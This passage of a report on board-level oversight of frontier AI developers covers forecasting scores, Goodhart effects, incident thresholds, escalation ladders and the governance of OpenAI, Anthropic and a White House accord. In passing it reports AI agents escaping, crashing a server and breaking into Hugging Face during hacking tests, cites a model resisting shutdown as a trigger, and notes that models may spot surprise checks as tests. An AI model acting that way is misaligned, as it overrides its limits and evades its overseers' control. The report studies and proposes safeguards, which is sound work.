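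Under this rule, directors get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A director who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 percent, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Nguyen and Fithian used a set of such rules to compare methods of estimating time horizons.

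Cotra published a forecast that a board could score this way. In January 2026 Cotra's median estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40. METR's figure of 27 hours in November gives these provisional scores:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome at 27 hours | Brier score |
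|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon above 15 hours | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Horizon above 24 hours | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Horizon above 40 hours | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.11. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. So far the January forecast looks better. The comparison is imperfect because METR's tasks have changed since then, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon.

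Directors should name the source they will use to settle each forecast. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's last forecast is borderline rather than a clear "no". Directors should write their forecasts privately, so that they do not copy the chair, and should also ask the chief executive for one.

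The scores are too noisy to rank directors. With two questions at each quarterly meeting, each director makes only eight forecasts a year. A director who says 70 percent each time, and is right about the probability, can expect an average score of 0.21, but luck could easily put it anywhere between 0.08 and 0.34. The direction of the errors is more useful. If nearly everyone expected fewer incidents than occurred, the board has been too optimistic about the company's controls.

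### Handing over to new directors

New directors tend to take the current level of an indicator as normal, and they may not notice that a threshold has drifted. If the board raises a threshold by 25 percent three times, the threshold almost doubles, although each increase looked modest to the directors who voted for it. A log of every threshold and the reasons for it lets new directors see the whole change.

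The reasons for an alarm level matter because they can go out of date. Suppose an earlier board set the alarm for the 100-hour safeguard at 38 hours and recorded that it had assumed a doubling time of 196 days. A new director can then see that the same reasoning, with the current estimate of the doubling time, gives 18 hours. Without that record, the director could only trust the original number or start again.

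The log should also contain the original readings, the alarms still open, the responses the board agreed to, and the forecasts. Past forecasts show new directors what surprised their predecessors, which is a good guide to what to question. A new director can practise by going through last year's log and forecasting each result before looking at it.

Ideally, new directors attend one meeting before their predecessors leave. But most of OpenAI's board left within days in November 2023, so new directors have to be able to understand the log without help from the people who wrote it. The head of internal audit could keep it, with a copy outside the company.

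### When an indicator becomes a target

Once pay or reputation depends on an indicator, people start managing the indicator. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern put this idea, now called Goodhart's law, in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI tests. A score is informative only while it is correlated with the ability it is meant to measure, and that correlation weakens when developers train models on public test questions or report results selectively. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to coaching pupils for an exam, and notes that a model can learn to sound humble while it still estimates its own accuracy poorly.

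*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites work by Manheim and Garrabrant that attributes Goodhart effects to selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. All of them could affect a board's indicators:

- Selection happens when a company tests five equally safe versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look 2.3 points safer than it is on average.
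- An intervention can improve the figure but not the thing it stands for. The definition sheet for serious incidents stops the detection clock at the first automated alert, so a company could cut its detection time by logging alerts that nobody reads. The time until directors hear would then rise, which is one reason to measure both.
- Adversarial behaviour is deliberate, as when a manager with a bonus at stake describes a break-in as minor.

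Surprise checks make manipulation riskier. If an outside evaluator recounts the incidents in three randomly chosen months of the year, any particular month has a 25 percent chance of being examined. If someone has manipulated the counts for six months, the evaluator has a 91 percent chance of examining at least one of them. The evaluator must still recognise the manipulation, and staff may learn of a check in advance. A model may also detect that a surprise check is a test. For tests of ability, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using unpublished questions and replacing them regularly. Even then, repeated testing can gradually fit a model to the test, because developers keep the changes that raise its score.

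A second source helps if developers have not also been trying to improve their models' results on it. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately tried to improve. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of task developers have not focused on. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore be specific to the skills that developers train, although the fourth measure has only about a year of data from before the change.

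Real work inside the company is probably the best second source for a developer, given the gap Naam found between horizons measured on tests and on real work. A board could measure both horizons directly and track the ratio of the test horizon to the real-work horizon. If the ratio kept rising, the test would be becoming less representative of the work it is supposed to represent.

The board should also keep the indicators out of bonus formulas. Some directors will raise the serious objection that executives pay attention to what they are paid for, and will conclude from a bonus based only on revenue that safety comes second. The pay committee could respond by judging executives' handling of safety at the end of the year, without a formula they can aim at. This reduces the incentive to make the indicators look good but does not remove it, because executives own shares and care about their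 reputations. Directors care about their reputations too, and may be reluctant to conclude that a threshold they chose was wrong.

### One year of the log

The log below is for an imaginary developer in 2027, and all its numbers are invented. The company needs a new safeguard before its best internal model reaches a horizon of 400 hours. Given a six-month response, a three-month wait and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the company should set the alarm at 71 hours. While two versions of the test overlap, a reading above 71 hours on either one raises the alarm. The company uses the old version to settle the forecasts until July.

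| Meeting | Horizon, old version | Horizon, new version | Average forecast of a crossing | Brier score | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 hours | Not yet in use | 10% | 0.01 | No alarm |
| April | 62 hours | 74 hours | 30% | 0.09 | New version raises the alarm |
| July | 101 hours | 118 hours | 85% | 0.02 | Alarm continues; old version retired after this meeting |
| October | Retired | 190 hours | 98% | 0.00 | Alarm continues; board chooses a harder forecast question |

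The other indicator is the longest time the company has taken to detect a serious incident since the previous meeting. It triggers an alarm if it exceeds seven days.

| Meeting | Longest detection time | Average forecast of a crossing | Brier score | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 days | 20% | 0.04 | No alarm |
| April | 11 days; corrected to 13 in July | 20% | 0.64 | Alarm raised by an alert in March |
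| July | 5 days | 60% | 0.36 | Alarm continues after one reading below the level |
| October | 4 days | 40% | 0.16 | Alarm ends after a second reading below the level |

The new version of the test gave results about 1.18 times as high as the old one, so 190 hours in October corresponds to about 161 on the old scale. After this adjustment, the horizon doubled every 4.2 months from January to October. A director who compared the two versions' results without adjusting them would have calculated 3.8 months. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, the model would reach 400 hours about four and a half months after the October meeting. Work that began in April would have finished in October, four and a half months before the model reached that level. If the board had relied on the old version and begun in July, it would have had only one and a half months to spare.

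The average Brier score was 0.03 for the horizon and 0.30 for detection time, partly because the horizon questions in January and October were easy. But the directors' forecasts about their own company's monitoring were worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent would have been. They expected no trouble in April, and after the alarm they expected more trouble than occurred. Four forecasts are too few to prove poor judgement, but they give the board a reason to ask internal audit how the monitoring works before making its next forecast.

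## What happens when an indicator crosses its threshold

Before any indicator crosses its threshold, the board has to decide who will be told, what management must answer, what directors may order and who can reverse the order. There is no standard procedure, so the chain and the ladder below are proposals. Examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and a recent White House accord show how much of these proposals boards could already carry out.

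### From a reading to a decision

1. Whoever supplies the figure writes to every member of the independent board committee and to the chief executive at the same time, within 24 hours of the reading.
2. The chief executive answers in writing within three working days. The answer covers whether the reading is right, what caused it, what the company has already done and what it proposes to do next.
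3. The committee meets within seven days of the reading, by video if necessary. It hears the supplier and the chief executive together, then the supplier alone.
4. The committee orders the response that the board attached to the threshold, or records why it chose a different one.
5. The committee decides what evidence would end the response, and when it will look at that evidence.

The process is most likely to fail at the fourth step, the committee's vote, because directors may be busy, divided or reluctant to confront a chief executive they like. A default helps by putting the agreed response into effect if the committee has not voted by the seventh day. If a committee of four splits evenly over a release, the default stops the release, which would otherwise go ahead, and the directors who want to continue have to find a majority and give their reasons. A default can also halt something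 by accident, for example because two directors are travelling, so the chair should be able to extend the deadline once, by a few days.

Seven days is too long to wait if an AI agent is already breaking into another company. Staff need the authority to stop an activity themselves, and the committee is better placed to decide whether to restart it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. If the restart had needed the committee's approval, directors would have had to ask what the agents had been doing. They might still have approved it, since nobody at OpenAI yet understood how serious the problem was.

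The minutes should record the reading, the threshold, when each person heard, management's answer, the options the committee considered, the vote and any dissent.

### A ladder of responses

The responses should range from cheap to very expensive. The examples below use the indicators and thresholds from the earlier sections.

| Response | Example of a trigger | Who orders it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
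| Written explanation | An outside reviewer's recommendation is overdue | Nobody; it is automatic | Five working days |
| Extra test by an outsider | The company took more than seven days to detect a serious incident | Committee chair | Test starts within two weeks |
| Order to build a safeguard | The best internal model passes the alarm level for its time horizon | Committee | Plan within two weeks; safeguard ready before the final threshold |
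| New conditions on an activity | Two serious incidents with different causes within six months | Committee | Until the committee has reviewed both causes |
| Pause of an activity inside the company | An AI system kept running when staff tried to shut it down | Committee chair for 72 hours, then the committee | Until the committee approves a restart |
| Halted release | Outside testers found a serious weakness in a safeguard that the release depends on | Committee | Until the same testers can no longer exploit it |

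A weak sign of trouble can justify a cheap response but not an expensive one. A response is worth its cost, on average, if the chance of harm is greater than

cost of the response / (size of the harm × share of the harm that the response prevents)

Suppose the possible harm is $5 billion. A two-week halt that costs $200 million and would prevent half of the harm is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 8 percent. A written explanation that costs $10,000 in staff time and would prevent only 1 percent of the harm is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.02 percent. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and deaths do not convert neatly into dollars. Still, the calculation shows why a board that can only halt a release will usually do nothing, because most warnings are too weak to justify a halt.

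Suppose that on a Monday, nine days before a model's release, outside testers find that users can get around its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The testers write to the committee and the chief executive that afternoon. On Thursday the chief executive replies that the weakness is real, that a repair will take three weeks, and that the company would like to release the model on time with extra monitoring. The committee meets on Friday and asks the testers whether monitoring would catch such attempts. They think it would catch about half. The committee halts the release, allows a trial with 20 vetted customers, and records that the halt will end when the testers have tried and failed to repeat the attack.

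Halting a release does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the company. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during the companies' own tests, so the ladder of responses has to cover training, testing and internal use as well.

### OpenAI's powerful committee

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the foundation's directors appoint and can remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the powers of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI signed the memorandum that October in return for the state not opposing its restructuring. The committee may require measures against a risk, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over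 the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee in this deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. He said its questions and requests for data also ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. This is one participant's account, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

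Management has its own procedure for release decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This is compatible with the memorandum if the committee reviews the chief executive's decision afterwards. But the framework dates from April 2025, and as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it to include the committee's power to stop a release, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter. If management decides what counts, it can narrow the committee's approval right without a vote. Setting thresholds in advance would remove some of this doubt, because crossing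 one would send the matter to the committee however management classified it.

The committee's access to information is weaker than its authority. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board, and he receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, plus any other information the board gets on AI safety. He is entitled only to what the board receives, so if it sees only a management dashboard, that is all he sees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into that incident.

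A less noticed clause of the memorandum could correct this. It requires the company to give the foundation, at no charge, the staff, AI models and access to research that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could probably use this clause to get access to unreleased models for an evaluator of its choice, and to have company staff extract incident data using the committee's definitions. It could then adopt the seven indicators without new legal power.

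Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may have to overrule a plan they have already supported there. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not be on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment as a foundation director in September 2026 appears to meet this condition, since Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards know the company better, but Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries more about their incentives, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential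 for profits".

OpenAI set a threshold before it had prepared the response. Its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability, and OpenAI had intended to add suitable safeguards to the framework before any model got that far. When its Astra model approached the critical level in hacking, the company paused some training and testing, so the threshold did have an effect. But by September it had classed Astra as critical without publishing the update, and Not For Private Gain argues that it was improvising the safeguards. A board can avoid this by setting an earlier threshold that gives the company enough time to prepare the safeguards.

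### Anthropic's board and the missing rule

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the election of the other three directors. The Trust's four directors could stop a release over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed.

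It is less clear that the question would reach the board. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make plain who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Delaware law places a company's business under the direction of its board, so even without such a requirement, Anthropic's directors could insist on approving any release they chose. But they would first have to know that a release was coming and that something was wrong with it, which a threshold could ensure. The board could resolve that no model goes on sale without its vote while an outside tester's serious finding remains open. This resolution needs only a majority of the directors, whereas changing the trust's role would take the agreement of several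 parties.

The arrangement still depends on who the trustees are. Frazier describes choosing them as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped select the first ones. The founders' involvement may protect the company's mission, or it may make the trustees less independent of them. Indicators cannot show which is true, but they would give the trustees evidence of how the directors they appointed respond to a warning, and the trustees can replace a director who ignores one.

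### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which later statements list SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two-page document has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

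- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

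The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
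| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The board's commitment is the weakest of the five. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for a missed deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may become stricter, since its text allows that the measures might one day become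 law. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

At a company whose board owns no indicators, directors at the committee's first meeting would probably see a timetable, a list of controls and a message from the internal team that it has started work. The audit might not be finished, because an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have had 31 days, and METR's small team needed 11 weeks for its study of Anthropic. The minimum standards might be finished only on the day of the meeting. Management would have written everything the directors saw, and the directors would have asked for none of the numbers. They could confirm that the company had kept its promises to the White House but could not tell whether its models were under control.

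Later meetings should be more useful because the auditor will have results by then. The committee's task would still be to ensure that the company fixes problems that others identify, and the accord's four layers include no stated power to stop a release. They also leave open whether executives or directors choose the auditor. A committee that wants a larger role could appoint the auditor itself and use its first meeting to adopt a definition sheet for serious incidents. The companies have already promised to prevent their models from entering other systems in unintended ways, so they will need to count such events anyway.

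The accord still helps directors who want their own indicators. It gives them a reason to ask for an independent committee and sends an outsider's findings directly to that committee.

### What safety frameworks and laws send to the board

A company's own safety framework could fill the gaps in the accord, but few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework.

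| What they scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole framework | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance, which includes board-level oversight | Median 20% |
| An executive in charge of risk | Median 0%; Anthropic 75% |
| Involvement of internal audit | 0% at seven of the 12 companies |
| A defined limit on acceptable risk | Below 25% at every company |

The governance score combines board-level oversight, decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency, so a company could reach the median without promising its directors much information about risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. If crossing a threshold only obliges a company to consider a pause, directors cannot tell afterwards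 whether it met that obligation.

Companies could also improve more on governance than in any other area by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 75 percent on governance, but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Risk analysis may need science that does not exist yet, whereas banks and airlines have run risk committees for decades.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and scoring involves a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped to write the framework behind the criteria. Some of the documents have changed since 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, written to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it weaker than the first, partly because it mostly covers models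 released outside the company.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the information the law requires goes to the public or the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the law sets no similar deadline for telling directors, so officials could hear of an incident before the board does. Large developers must also let employees raise concerns about catastrophic risk anonymously, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. The law therefore entitles directors to hear the concerns employees choose to report, but not to see test results or be told when a threshold is crossed.

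Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, thinks the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary plan and being honest about it. Fortune (2026) reported his view in an article on the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law. The legal duty may still matter to directors, because Delaware's duty of oversight is strongest for risks of breaking the law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring a report to the board on how well the company manages the largest risks. Signatories must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code lets the company choose the figures, so management could define the entire report and still satisfy the code.

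### Whether information or power matters more

One view is that information changes little unless directors can stop a release. Boeing's directors received extensive safety reports before the accident of January 2024, and the reports did not prevent it. A chief executive who knows that directors cannot or will not stop anything can acknowledge every warning and carry on. On this view, reformers should secure a veto and independent directors before working on dashboards.

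The opposite view is that boards usually have enough power but lack the evidence to use it. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they offered the public no evidence and the dismissal did not last. Kolter's testimony also supports this view, since it says the committee formally requested only two delays, while its requests for data caused several others. Those requests avoided a confrontation, though it probably helped that everyone knew the committee could go further.

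A rough calculation shows when each side is right. For a board to stop a dangerous release, its directors must learn of the danger, have the power to act and be willing to use it. Suppose the chances are 30 percent for learning of it, 90 percent for having the power and 50 percent for being willing. The board then stops the release

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 13.5%

of the time. Doubling the chance that directors learn of the danger raises this to 27 percent, while making their power certain raises it only to 15 percent. At a company where directors have only a 10 percent chance of being able to act, the starting figure is 1.5 percent. Better information then raises it to 3 percent, and power as strong as the other board's raises it to 13.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the best reform depends on which of the three is scarcest.

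OpenAI's board, and probably Anthropic's, seems to lack information more than formal power. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, and Anthropic's directors could give themselves that power by resolution. At a company whose founder or chief executive can replace the directors at will, the board's greater shortage is power, and indicators would mostly document decisions it could not change.

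Willingness is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Directors may be reluctant to act because they own shares, admire the chief executive or fear that a competitor will release a similar model the following week. A threshold helps a little, because the directors chose it before they knew which product it would delay, and with a default response no director has to start the argument for acting. The directors can still vote to override the response, which is legitimate and sometimes right if the minutes record their reasons. A board that overrides the same threshold three times in a row should either raise it openly or ask whether it ever intended to act on it.
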